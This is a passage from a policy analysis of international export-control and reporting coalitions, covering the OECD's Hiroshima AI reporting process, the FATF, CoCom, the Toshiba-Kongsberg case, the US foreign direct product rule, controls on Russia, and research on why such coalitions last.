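According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, several firms said that filling in the form had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between their lawyers, engineers and executives. They also strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, because they thought it would punish honest companies and discourage others from taking part. They may well be right, but without some kind of ranking, an outsider can't easily use the reports to choose between two companies.

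### Who reports, and what happens if they stop

The OECD launched a simpler version of the questionnaire in May 2026, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and firms that only use AI. At the end of November, the OECD website showed 35 reports from 2026 and 25 from 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, as did a preparatory school in South Korea. The operator of the Paris metro joined in 2026. Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers were missing from both years.

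The framework asks for a report every year, but nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not done so again after more than twelve months. (The parent company's report may cover one of the nine, TELUS Digital.) When the OECD (2026) launched the new version, it named about 55 organisations that had promised to use it. Six months later, only about 20 of them had a 2026 report online. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that did not.

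The penalty for an organisation that stops reporting is slight. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says reporting organisations may appear, with their logos, on a "brand" webpage. The OECD may remove an organisation that goes more than a year without reporting, gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with its report. But staff check only that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has included links that work. They do not assess whether the answers are true, so someone else would have to discover a false answer.

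Supporters can point out that voluntary reporting sometimes becomes compulsory. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies first reported their greenhouse gas emissions in whatever form they liked. A common framework followed in 2017, and some governments later made reporting mandatory. When Britain required listed companies to report, they cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers.

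Saeri and colleagues put AI at the start of that path and describe the Hiroshima reports as voluntary, self-attested and unverified. They examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies and found that 32 of the top 100 acknowledged no AI risks. Among general-purpose AI developers, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Companies left to choose their own topics evidently did not concentrate on the risks that experts worry about most.

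### Who could do for AI what banks do for the FATF

Banks act on the FATF's verdicts because their own supervisors expect them to. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that when the grey list changed on 30 October 2026, a US Treasury unit told American financial institutions to consider the FATF's position when reviewing their obligations and risk policies. A bank that ignored the list and then handled criminal money would struggle to justify that to its supervisors. Market enforcement therefore depends partly on national law, even though the FATF has no law of its own.

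It also helps that banks can easily act on a listing. A compliance officer can look up a country in seconds, and a large bank rarely loses much by dropping a few customers in a small economy. The listed country, however, can't easily find another route into the dollar system.

Cloud providers are in some ways the closest match for banks, because they know who rents large amounts of compute and can cut a customer off quickly. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google also develop AI and have invested in other leading developers, so they would often be judging their own products or their best customers. They are better placed to refuse an unfamiliar company that suddenly wants thousands of chips. The US rule of November 2026 on chips for overseas data centres gives operators a legal reason to find out who such customers are.

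Insurers would have their own motive, since they pay when something goes wrong. An insurer could ask a developer for an independently checked safety report before covering it, and charge more if it had none. But insurers normally set prices from past losses, and Saeri and colleagues point out that AI changes too quickly for past incidents to be a good guide to future harm. A developer could also go without insurance unless a law required it.

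The G7 has already tried using insurers in another field. Since December 2022, Western firms have been allowed to ship Russian oil to other countries, or insure those shipments, only if the oil sells below a price cap. Russia responded by building up a fleet of old tankers insured elsewhere.

Chip sellers have the most leverage over frontier AI developers, who have few other suppliers, but the least reason to use it. A bank that drops a small country gives up a minor account, while a chip company that refused a leading AI developer would lose one of its largest customers to a competitor. It would probably refuse only if a government required it to, and that requirement would be an ordinary export control.

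Customers and investors may be easier to recruit. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large companies could favour suppliers with good Hiroshima reports when buying AI systems. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose that the US securities regulator clarify how its existing disclosure rules apply to AI. A company that misleads its shareholders can face legal consequences, which gives it a stronger reason to be accurate than being listed on the OECD's webpage does. But these rules apply only to companies that must report to the regulator.

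All of these parties would still need a judgment on whether a company complies before they could act, and nobody produces one. The OECD publishes what companies send it, and the companies oppose being ranked. An AI version of the FATF would need a standard precise enough for a company to fail, evaluators with access to evidence, and published results. The response of a cloud provider or an insurer would matter much only once these were in place.

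Such a body could judge countries instead of companies, for example on whether they let controlled chips leak to other buyers. G7 leaders and AI executives discussed access to frontier models at the Evian summit in June 2026. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) mentions a reported American plan for "trusted partners", which would also sort countries in some way. Experience with grey-listing suggests that a similar list for AI would work best on states that depend on foreign chips and cloud services. It would have much less effect on the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are.

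## How members are made to comply

The regimes themselves cannot punish anyone, so enforcement depends on each member's prosecutors, customs officers and intelligence agencies, and sometimes on pressure from the strongest member. A bank that ignores the FATF's grey list may have to answer to its own supervisor. Normally, only the government that licenses an exporter's sales can punish the exporter.

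### National enforcement and its gaps

A company that lies on a licence application commits a crime in its own country, so the deterrent is only as strong as that country's law. Until the late 1980s, prosecutors had two years to bring an export case in Norway and three in Japan, and illegal sales can easily stay hidden longer than that.

Customs and licensing officials also try to prevent legal shipments from being diverted. CoCom's members relied on two documents, as Wrubel explains in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989). If a British firm sold a controlled computer to an Italian buyer, the Italian government issued a certificate stating that the buyer would not re-export it without permission, and later a second document confirming that it had arrived. British officials could also ask for a declaration of how the buyer would use the computer. These documents were little help when the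 exporter misdescribed the goods, and Soviet buyers could also get goods through Sweden, Austria and Switzerland, which were not members.

Members shared some information about enforcement, but a government had little reason to report its own firms. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then changed its mind because a French firm could supply similar presses, and asked CoCom for an exception. Investigators found that the French had already exported such machines to the Soviet Union without consulting CoCom. But France never admitted it, so CoCom turned down the American request and Cyril Bath lost the sale.

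Wrubel writes that the United States generally overlooked its allies' evasions until the Toshiba case of 1987, because it feared that pressing the allies might destroy CoCom.

### The pipeline embargo of 1982

The United States was much less patient over the Siberian gas pipeline, even though CoCom did not embargo the goods in dispute. West European firms were supplying equipment for the pipeline, which would carry Soviet gas to their own countries. When the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan responded by restricting exports of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. A British or French company could no longer export a turbine for the pipeline if it contained rotors and blades from General Electric (Cogswell 1984, *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo*).

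On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to European firms that made equipment under American licences, even if the goods contained no American parts. This was an extraterritorial control, a rule by which one state claims authority over sales made abroad. It also applied to contracts that firms had already signed, so a company that obeyed the ban would owe damages to the Soviet Union.

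The European Community (1982) sent a legal protest in August. It argued that a state may regulate what happens on its territory and what its own nationals do, but these companies were in Europe and had their legal seat there. It objected that the Americans seemed to be claiming authority over the goods themselves, although "goods and technology do not have any nationality". The Community also pointed out that American law forbade American companies to join foreign boycotts of friendly countries. Cogswell found the arguments from international law convincing, partly because the US Supreme Court had just treated a Japanese-owned company as American because it was incorporated in the United States.

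The European governments didn't wait for a court ruling. Britain, West Germany and Italy ordered their firms to carry out their contracts, according to the newspaper report *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S*. A French freighter left Le Havre with three compressors for the pipeline, and Washington responded by cutting off American goods and technology to the two French manufacturers. Margaret Thatcher, normally one of Reagan's closest allies, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend."

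By November American diplomats had negotiated a draft agreement with the allies. The declassified minutes of the National Security Council (1982) show that Reagan's advisers disagreed about what the sanctions had achieved. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, believed the allies would not have changed their position without the pain the sanctions caused. But he also described most of the draft as an agreement to consider an agreement, and saw nothing new in its promises about CoCom.

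Malcolm Baldrige, the commerce secretary, thought the sanctions were at their most effective and would weaken within a couple of years as companies found ways around them. He expected a French firm, Alsthom-Atlantique, to take over General Electric's business in turbine rotors. Weinberger replied that most observers thought this would take at least two years. George Shultz, the secretary of state, expected the Soviet Union to finish the pipeline eventually and did not want the sanctions still in force then, because they would look like a failure.

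Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, less than five months after extending them. In a radio address published by the Reagan Library (1982), he said the allies had agreed to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, to strengthen existing controls on strategic goods, and to monitor their financial dealings with the Soviet Union. The Reagan Library's record of his exchange with reporters that day includes the remark that the Europeans "gave up pretty much nothing".

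The reporter was mostly right, because the pause in gas contracts, though a real concession, was temporary, and the agreement did not oblige any European government to change its law. Cogswell cites a congressional estimate that American firms lost more than $850 million in exports and at least 25,000 jobs because of the embargo. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the embargo had damaged relations with the allies and had little effect on the Soviet Union. A House committee then proposed requiring a new law before the President could apply such controls abroad, though the Senate's bill did not go that far.

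### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Five years later, American pressure on two allies did lead to new laws. The case began when a spy ring run by John Walker, a former US Navy submariner, warned the Soviet Union that the Americans could track its submarines by their propeller noise. A Soviet trade organisation then looked for machines that could make smoother propellers. In 1980 it contacted a small Japanese trading firm, which brought in Toshiba Machine, in which Toshiba owned just over half the shares.

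Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four computer-controlled milling machines for $17.4 million. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that guided them.

CoCom banned sales to the Soviet bloc of machine tools that could move along three or more axes, and Toshiba Machine's had nine. The company told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model for an electricity company in Leningrad, and Kongsberg gave Norwegian officials a matching story. The machines went to a shipyard. Japanese officials did not question the application or notice that the machine being shipped differed from the one on the permit. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four more machines, with five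 axes each, for $10.7 million and disguised them as drilling machines.

Accounts differ on how the sales came to light. Japanese officials said the trading firm's manager in Moscow threatened to expose the deal unless someone paid him, and that he wrote to CoCom when nobody did. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from clues, which apparently included quieter Soviet submarines. Both accounts may be true, but in neither did Japanese or Norwegian export control officials discover the fraud. The public learned of it from a Detroit newspaper in April 1987.

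Nobody knows how much damage the sales did. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion to catch up. Other estimates ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. Soviet engineers had also made progress without Western help, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from these machines.

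Japan acted within months. The government barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the company an estimated $100 million or more. The government also raised the maximum prison sentence for breaking CoCom's rules from three years to five, and the maximum export ban from one year to three. It promised to increase its export control staff from 40 to 80, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The National Academies later described these changes as "fundamental reforms".

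A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives in 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that the charges covered only parts and software the company had supplied after the original sales. The three-year deadline for prosecuting the sale of the machines themselves had passed.

Norway had six officials overseeing export licences, compared with 488 in the US Commerce Department's licensing office. The Norwegian government closed Kongsberg's trading arm, charged its manager with giving false information and reviewed every export licence the company had received since 1970. It also proposed a law that would give prosecutors ten years to bring a case and increase the licensing staff by about half.

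### The American ban came after the reforms

Washington's first penalty was an administrative one, suspending the blanket permission under which Toshiba and Kongsberg imported American goods, Tech Monitor reported. Officials then had to approve each sensitive purchase separately. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios outside the Capitol and introduced bills to shut the companies out of the American market for up to five years. In September 1987, Reagan responded that technology diversion was a broader problem than the two firms' violations (Reagan Library, 1987).

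CoCom's members met in January 1988 and agreed to tighten enforcement while shortening the control list. *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*, a news report on the meeting, reports that officials hoped this would dissuade Congress from passing sanctions. Congress passed them anyway that August, as part of a large trade act. For three years, the sanctions banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and excluded their parent companies from most federal contracts. Americans could still buy Toshiba televisions and laptops, so Galeev and Sastry overstate the sanctions when they describe them as a full ban on imports of Toshiba products.

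The import ban cannot have caused the Japanese and Norwegian reforms, because both governments had announced them a year earlier. The threat of a much wider ban probably mattered more. Toshiba Machine had received $28.1 million for the eight machines, while Toshiba's business in the United States was worth at least $2.3 billion a year. Kongsberg was developing a missile for the US Navy and could have lost that contract.

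### The foreign direct product rule

Toshiba Machine had broken Japanese law, but the United States also claims authority over some foreign sales that are legal where they take place. Its main tool is the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* dates the rule to 1959. The pipeline embargo likewise covered goods that European plants made using American technical data.

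The rule works in three steps.

1. *How the product was made.* Officials ask whether the manufacturer used certain American technology or software, or a factory whose main equipment came from such technology.
2. *Where the product is going.* The rule applies only to particular goods for particular countries or companies, which the US government specifies in its regulations.
3. *The licence.* If the product meets both conditions, the seller needs an American licence, just as if it were shipping the goods from California. A seller that ignores this risks a fine or losing access to American products.

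Suppose a factory in Malaysia makes a chip for a customer in Russia. The chip contains no American parts, but the engineers designed it with American software and the factory made it on American machines. The factory therefore needs a licence from Washington, which will almost certainly refuse. If the factory ships the chip anyway, it might lose the software and spare parts it needs to stay in business. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes Emily Kilcrease, an expert on economic security, as saying that virtually every chip in the world depends on American tools or design software.

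A separate American rule covers foreign products that contain more than a certain share of American parts. A manufacturer can escape that rule by buying parts elsewhere, but it may have to replace its software and much of its factory to escape the foreign direct product rule.

### The coalition against Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States applied the foreign direct product rule to a wide range of goods bound for Russia, but it exempted most exports from countries that adopted similar controls. If the chip factory in the example were in Germany, it would need permission from the German authorities instead of the American ones. Wolf and Weinstein wrote in WorldECR that this approach had worked very well.

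The coalition consisted of the United States, the 27 members of the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Taiwan joined later. Many of these governments had to stretch their sanctions laws to take part, but within months their officials had set up information-sharing arrangements that would normally have taken years.

Since nobody could inspect every shipment, the United States, the EU, Japan and Britain drew up a common list of the goods Russia most needed for its weapons. By 2024 it contained 50 customs codes, ranked in tiers. The top tier consists of chips, such as processors and memory, that Russia uses in missiles and drones and cannot easily make itself. Companies, banks and customs officers use the list to decide which orders to check most carefully, such as a sudden order for thousands of processors from a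 new trading firm in Kazakhstan.

Direct exports of these goods from the coalition to Russia fell steeply. Much of the trade then moved to other routes, especially through China and Hong Kong, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Russia's neighbours in the Caucasus and Central Asia. Investigators have continued to find Western chips in Russian weapons, so the controls did not cut off the supply. But they made it slower and more expensive, because Russian buyers had to pay intermediaries for the extra risk.

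Customs statistics often record the value of goods rather than their number, so when prices rise, the figures can understate how far imports have fallen. Suppose Russia spent $100 million a year on certain chips before the war and $90 million a year afterwards, while the price of each chip rose by half. It would be getting 40% fewer chips, even though its spending had fallen by only 10%.

Controls are weakest in third countries because a reseller in Turkey or Kazakhstan may not be breaking any local law. *Hard Then, Harder Now* points out that none of America's partners has a rule like the foreign direct product rule, which leaves the United States to pursue most resellers. The EU instead requires exporters of the most sensitive goods to include a ban on re-export to Russia in their contracts. This causes less offence abroad, but it relies on European companies to police their own customers.

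### The argument over coercing allies

The case for coercion is that an informal group cannot stop a member from taking an order that the others have refused, but pressure from a powerful member can leave the seller worse off for taking it, as happened to Toshiba. Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests but agreed to sell after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. If Washington had confronted France over those sales, it might have prevented the Japanese one as well.

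Lind and Mastanduno argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that allies eventually resent the pressure, and their companies start to remove American technology from their products so that American rules no longer apply. The clearest example is satellites. After the United States tightened its controls, foreign manufacturers began to design satellites without American parts, and the American share of the world market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005.

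The controls may have contributed to that decline, but foreign satellite makers were also improving in those years, so the decline does not show how much business the controls alone took away. American leverage over chips is likely to last longer than it did over satellites, because a satellite maker only had to replace some components, whereas a chipmaker would have to replace its design software and many of its machines. But each time Washington uses the rule, it gives more companies a reason to pay for alternatives.

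Both sides could be right about different periods. Baldrige and Weinberger made much the same point about turbine rotors in 1982, when they disagreed mainly about how long the French would take to replace the rotors. If leverage fades, it is most valuable for persuading an ally to pass its own law, which can outlast the leverage.

The main cases suggest when this is likely to work.

| Case | Had the allies accepted the aim? | What Washington used | Result |
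|---|---|---|---|
| Siberian pipeline, 1982 | No | Penalties on European firms | American retreat |
| Toshiba-Kongsberg, 1987 | Yes | Threat of losing the American market | Stricter laws and more inspectors |
| Russia, from 2022 | Yes | Exemption from American rules | Matching controls in over 35 countries |

In 1987 Japan and Norway already had laws against the sales, and their own companies had lied to them. Stricter enforcement let both governments show that they had been careless rather than disloyal. In 1982 the United States told governments to stop a project they had approved and still wanted. Giving in would have meant breaking contracts, losing jobs and admitting that American law applied in Europe. The 1957 quarrel over the China differential resembled the 1982 dispute, since most members no longer believed in that rule.

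Members of the coalition against Russia also gained something by complying. A government that adopted the controls won its companies an exemption from most of the American ones and kept the licensing decisions for itself. That made the extraterritorial rule much easier to accept than in 1982, when European firms could not get a comparable exemption.

The Netherlands may be an exception to the pattern. A former American official told Lind and Mastanduno that it agreed to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China only "under significant duress", but the Dutch government put the restrictions into national law.

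## What research says about which coalitions last

American pressure helped create CoCom and tighten it after the Toshiba case. But several control coalitions have lasted for decades with little pressure on anyone, so something else must also keep them going. Scholars who study how long international organisations survive have mostly looked at formal ones with a treaty and a staff.

### Why a coalition might survive

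According to hegemonic stability theory, a coalition needs a dominant state that wants the result enough to bribe or force the others into helping. Michael Lipson describes another theory, by Joseph Grieco, in which weaker states join to gain some say over what the dominant state does.

Lind and Mastanduno argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that this kind of leadership is difficult to sustain. America's partners have less to fear from China and more trade to lose, so they agree with Washington on only a narrow set of controls. To keep their cooperation, American leaders have to show restraint, even though politicians at home gain by looking tougher on China than their opponents.

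Realists, who explain world politics mainly through power and security, expect states to cooperate against a shared danger and to stop when it passes. Other scholars emphasize group size, arguing that a few states that make most of a product should find it easier to agree than forty would, and that each can more easily see what the others are selling.

A coalition may also last because its members have to do little to stay in it. In *Cooperation under Autonomy*, Vabulas and Snidal (2020) study groups of states that meet repeatedly at a high level without a treaty or a secretariat. They suggest that such groups survive partly because members can easily repurpose them. France, Germany and Poland started the Weimar Triangle in 1991 to help with reconciliation, and ten years later used it to support Poland's entry into the EU. Relations cooled after the Polish election of 2015, but the members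 did not have to abolish the group, and in 2018 Angela Merkel tried to revive it to discuss energy, Russia and refugees.

Institutions also last out of habit. Robert Keohane argued in 1984 that states keep even mediocre institutions because building new ones is harder. Officials learn the procedures, companies arrange their business around the rules, and an organisation's staff look for new tasks when the old ones run out. Control coalitions have few or no staff of their own, so the habits that sustain them are probably those of national licensing officers and the exporters they deal with.

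### Dead organisations and zombies

Three datasets give some idea of how often international organisations fail. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni published the largest study of formal organisations in 2020. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) examines economic organisations that still exist but achieve little. Of the three datasets, only Vabulas and Snidal's covers informal groups.

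| | Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | Gray | Vabulas and Snidal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 561 formal organisations founded 1815–2005 | 70 economic organisations with secretariats, 1948–2013 | 149 informal groups founded since 1815 |
| What counts as dead | Dissolved, expired, merged, replaced, or inactive for ten years | Inactive or missing from a standard yearbook in a given year | Inactive for ten years, with no replacement |
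| Share dead | 39% | About 10% | 13% |
| Other results | Average age at death 23 years | About 38% zombies | 24% gained a treaty, a secretariat or both |

The death rates of 39% for formal organisations and 13% for informal groups aren't directly comparable because they are based on different definitions of death. Almost half of the formal organisations that died had merged with another body or given way to a successor, and Vabulas and Snidal don't count an informal group as dead when another replaces it. Without mergers and successions, the death rate for formal organisations falls to about 20%.

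Informal groups are also younger than formal organisations. Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, report that the number of informal groups has grown from 27 in 1990 to more than 140. About half of the formal organisations that died did so within twenty years of their founding. If mergers and successions were as common among young organisations as among old ones, roughly 10% of formal organisations died without a successor in their first twenty years. That is close to the 13% for informal groups, where the surviving groups are 19 years old on average. This rough comparison suggests that informality has little effect on how long a group lasts.

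Even that may overstate how long informal groups last. Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge that they were more likely to find groups that left records, and a coalition that met twice and then stopped usually leaves very few.

CoCom and Wassenaar fit neither kind of count well. Neither was founded by a treaty, but both had permanent offices, which would rule them out of Vabulas and Snidal's data. The MTCR and the Australia Group do qualify. *The New Terrain of Global Governance* uses a broader definition, counting any organisation that states founded with a non-binding document as informal. By that definition, informal organisations make up a third of those now operating, but the study maps their membership and doesn't track which ones ended.

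Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also compared which kinds of formal organisation died. Technical and scientific organisations were the least likely to die, and organisations with worldwide membership outlived regional ones. Older organisations were less likely to die than young ones. Large organisations also did better, though this may be because successful organisations attract members. Of the 47 organisations that existed on the eve of the First World War, 31 survived it, and the survivors had on average twice as many members as the rest.

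Security organisations had the highest death rate, but the difference was statistically significant only when she didn't count successions and mergers as deaths. So they tend to disappear without a replacement, often because a war or a shift in power removes their purpose. Her follow-up study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, also finds that outside shocks are a leading cause of death. Export control groups have a security purpose but do technical work. CoCom lost its purpose as security organisations often do, but its members replaced it, as states usually do with technical organisations.

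These results don't cover the consensus rule. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left out voting rules because she thought it too hard to compare them across two centuries.

### Meeting without achieving anything

Gray's zombie organisations are relevant here because several control regimes still meet but struggle to add anything important to their lists. She estimated how much each organisation's members would normally trade with each other, given the size of their economies, the distance between them and similar factors. She counted an organisation that met in a given year as alive if its members traded at least that much and as a zombie if they traded less.

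This test is crude because members may trade little for reasons the organisation can't affect, and an organisation may do useful work in another field. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, achieved little in trade but became a respected peacekeeper. Still, the test identifies organisations that a simple list of meetings would miss.

Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive when their staff had real authority and worked in a city where people wanted to live. She measured a city's appeal by the hardship pay that the US State Department gives its employees there. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM is based in Georgetown, Guyana, which was fairly prosperous when the organisation began but later became poor and violent. In her model, an organisation in a city with Georgetown's level of hardship is about as likely to be a zombie as to be alive.

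Nobody seems to have done a similar study of export control regimes. Trade would be the wrong measure for them, and many have no staff to study. A researcher could instead count important additions to the control list, measure how long members take to put them into law, and count the officials each member assigns to licensing. In a 2026 policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray suggests comparing an organisation's current meetings and activities with its past ones, which would suit these regimes better. The MTCR looks stagnant by that standard, because it held no plenary in 2025.

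An inactive group may still revive. Gray notes that states sometimes let security organisations lie dormant until they need them. The usual ten-year rule, applied to full meetings, would have classed the Nuclear Suppliers Group as dead in 1987, but the group revived in 1991.

### When it pays to cheat

A coalition can also fail because its members secretly break the rules. Charles Lipson's *Why are some international agreements informal?* draws on economists' work on agreements that no court can enforce. Members keep such agreements when the future benefits of a good reputation outweigh the immediate gain from cheating.

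A simple model makes this more precise. Suppose a member gains *v* from the regime each year, and values each future year's benefits at a fraction *δ* of the previous year's. It can make a forbidden sale for a one-off gain of *g*. The other members will discover the sale with probability *p*, and if they do, they will exclude the member permanently.

A member that is shut out loses *δv* + *δ*²*v* + *δ*³*v* and so on, which adds up to *δv*/(1 − *δ*). It faces this loss only with probability *p*, so it resists the sale if

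*g* ≤ *pδv*/(1 − *δ*).

With *v* = 1 and *δ* = 0.9, an excluded member loses the equivalent of nine years' benefits. If the others have an even chance of discovering the sale, the member will sell only if it gains more than 4.5 years' benefits. If they have a one-in-ten chance, the threshold falls to 0.9, so a gain of one year's benefits is enough to make the sale worthwhile.

Doubts about the regime's future also weaken it and can help cause its collapse. If members come to believe that the regime has a 10% chance of ending each year, they value next year's benefits at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With an even chance of discovery, the limit then falls from 4.5 to about 2.1.

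The model's biggest weakness when applied to export controls is its assumption that a member that cheats can lose all the coalition's benefits. If other countries stop a hostile government from building missiles, a member that cheated is safer too. It can lose only what the others can withhold, such as information about refused sales, easier trade with members, or the status of belonging. Only these benefits count towards *v*, and they may be small. The American licence exception for countries with matching controls is valuable partly because Washington can take it away.

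The model also assumes that the others will exclude a cheat, but expelling a major supplier might only free it to sell more. If a powerful state adds its own penalty, worth *F* to the member, the limit becomes *p*(*δv*/(1 − *δ*) + *F*). With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, *F* would have to equal 36 years of benefits to bring the limit back to 4.5. Improving detection is usually easier than imposing such a large penalty, although the threat to Toshiba's American business was large enough for Japan to take it seriously.

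Several important kinds of failure don't fit the model. Toshiba Machine deceived its own government, so Japan never weighed the gains against the risks. Britain openly broke with the China differential in 1957. Russia breaks no Wassenaar rule when it vetoes an addition to the control list.

Coalitions may also survive some cheating. Charles Lipson cites 1989 reports that OPEC members were ignoring their oil quotas, and OPEC had dropped its enforcement section in the 1960s. The organisation still exists, and its members evidently gained enough from meeting and negotiating to tolerate a good deal of cheating.

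### Six coalitions compared

The table sets the six main cases side by side. Ages are as of December 2026.

| | Founding shock | Concentration of supply | Rival inside or outside | Decision rule | Source of penalties | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Start of the Cold War | High, then falling | Outside | Unanimity, including on sales | National law, American pressure | 44 years, ended 1994 |
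| Wassenaar | End of the Cold War, Iraq's weapons | Moderate; some chip producers outside | Russia inside, China outside | Consensus on the list | National law | 30 years so far |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | India's 1974 test | High at first, lower now | Russia and China inside | Consensus | National law | 51 years so far, with a long gap in meetings |
| MTCR | No single event | Moderate; China sells drones from outside | Russia inside, China outside | Consensus | National law, American sanctions | 39 years so far |
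| FATF | No single event | Not a supply control, but a few large banks handle most dollar payments | Russia inside, suspended since 2023 | Members decide; most countries judged have no vote | Banks and investors | 37 years so far |
| Hiroshima process | Spread of ChatGPT | High for the most advanced models | Chinese developers outside | Each organisation decides whether to report | Removal from a webpage | 3 years so far |

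The only coalition that has ended is CoCom, which excluded its rival. All four surviving coalitions that are at least thirty years old include Russia. But CoCom also had a different kind of purpose. It existed to oppose one group of countries, so it lost its purpose when those countries changed. The others target a type of weapon or crime, which can outlast any particular enemy. The pattern therefore doesn't show that admitting a rival makes a coalition last.

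Including a rival may, however, make a coalition harder to shut down. CoCom's members could agree among themselves to end it, but Wassenaar includes Russia, so the other members would have to persuade Russia to end it or leave one by one and give up a control list they still use.

### Counterexamples

None of the five explanations fits every case. CoCom's history does not fit easily with the idea that a coalition needs a leading state, because the United States was at its most dominant when CoCom ended, and favoured ending it. Michael Lipson points out that hegemonic stability theory would also have wrongly predicted no successor to CoCom, since American power had declined relative to its allies since the 1940s. The Netherlands, rather than a leading state, invited the Nuclear Suppliers Group to resume its meetings in 1991.

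There is similar evidence from formal organisations. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that organisations are more likely to die as a larger share of their members leave. But when the leading state in a region leaves, the organisation tends to survive, and that state often returns after reforms. This is only a correlation, and a powerful state may be more willing to leave an organisation that it expects to survive.

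The Wassenaar Arrangement is the clearest counterexample to the theory that a coalition needs a shared threat. Its members could not agree on a target in 1996, and since 2022 many of them have regarded a fellow member as the main threat, yet they still meet every year.

Controls work better when supply is concentrated, but concentration doesn't seem to keep a coalition together. The Nuclear Suppliers Group survived while nuclear technology spread well beyond its founders. Producers of a single commodity have a poor record, even though they might be expected to cooperate easily. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni lists defunct organisations of banana, copper, iron ore and tin exporters, most of which lasted less than thirty years. A group that depends on one product is vulnerable to changes in the market for it, which is a worrying precedent for a coalition built around one generation of chips.

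Light obligations don't guarantee that participants stay, either. The Hiroshima process requires very little, yet many of the organisations that reported in 2025 have not done so again. Companies had little reason to complete a form that brought them almost nothing. CoCom lasted 44 years even though any member could veto another's exports. Its members accepted this while they thought the controls protected them.

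CoCom ended even though its officials had met every week for decades, a habit that should have preserved it. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies 21 other major organisations that have ended since 1815 despite their members' investment in them. However, CoCom's practices continued after the committee ended, first in national licensing and then in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

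The explanations may matter at different stages. A shock or a shared threat helps start a coalition, and a leading state can push the first members to pass laws. After that, a useful list and a low burden of membership may be enough to keep the coalition going, though not to make it expand its controls. The cases fit this sequence fairly well, but they can't prove it.

### The limits of six cases

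Six cases are too few to separate five explanations. If each explanation were either true or false of a coalition, there would be 32 possible combinations, and the table could show at most six of them. All four export control regimes let any member block changes to their control lists, so their survival can't show whether that rule helps or harms.

The cases aren't independent either. The United States helped found all six, and many governments and officials took part in several of them. Wassenaar inherited most of its methods from CoCom, so its survival isn't separate evidence that those methods work. Five of the six still exist, and the Hiroshima process is too recent to show much about durability.

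The most serious problem is that these coalitions are well known because they lasted, or at least lasted long enough to leave archives. A fair test would also include proposals that never led to a second meeting and groups that officials stopped attending. Those failures might also have had a leading state, a shared threat and concentrated supply. If so, those factors would not explain why the well-known coalitions survived.

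Comparing the same coalition at different times avoids part of this problem. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had much the same members and the same consensus rule in 1990 and 1992. In between, the news from Iraq emerged and France changed its position on safeguards, so these were probably the main causes of the group's revival, and its rules mattered less. But the members could act quickly in 1991 partly because the group still existed, with guidelines they already applied and a list they could extend.

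## Coordinating controls on chips and chipmaking machines

Governments that wanted to keep advanced AI chips from China in 2022 had no suitable group to revive, unlike the nuclear suppliers in 1991. Russia could block additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, and Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, was not a member. The governments relied instead on American rules, an unpublished understanding among three countries, and national laws that only partly match.

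### A few firms in a few countries

Compute looks suited to control by a small coalition because so few firms can make the chips. American companies such as Nvidia design them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. High-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor, feeds it data. The factories depend on lithography machines, which use light and a patterned mask to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The previous generation, immersion machines, shines deep ultraviolet light through a film of water.

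The shares below are rough industry estimates.

| Product | Main makers | Where | Share of world supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced processors | TSMC | Taiwan | About 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Nearly all |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | All |
| Immersion lithography machines | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan | Nearly all |
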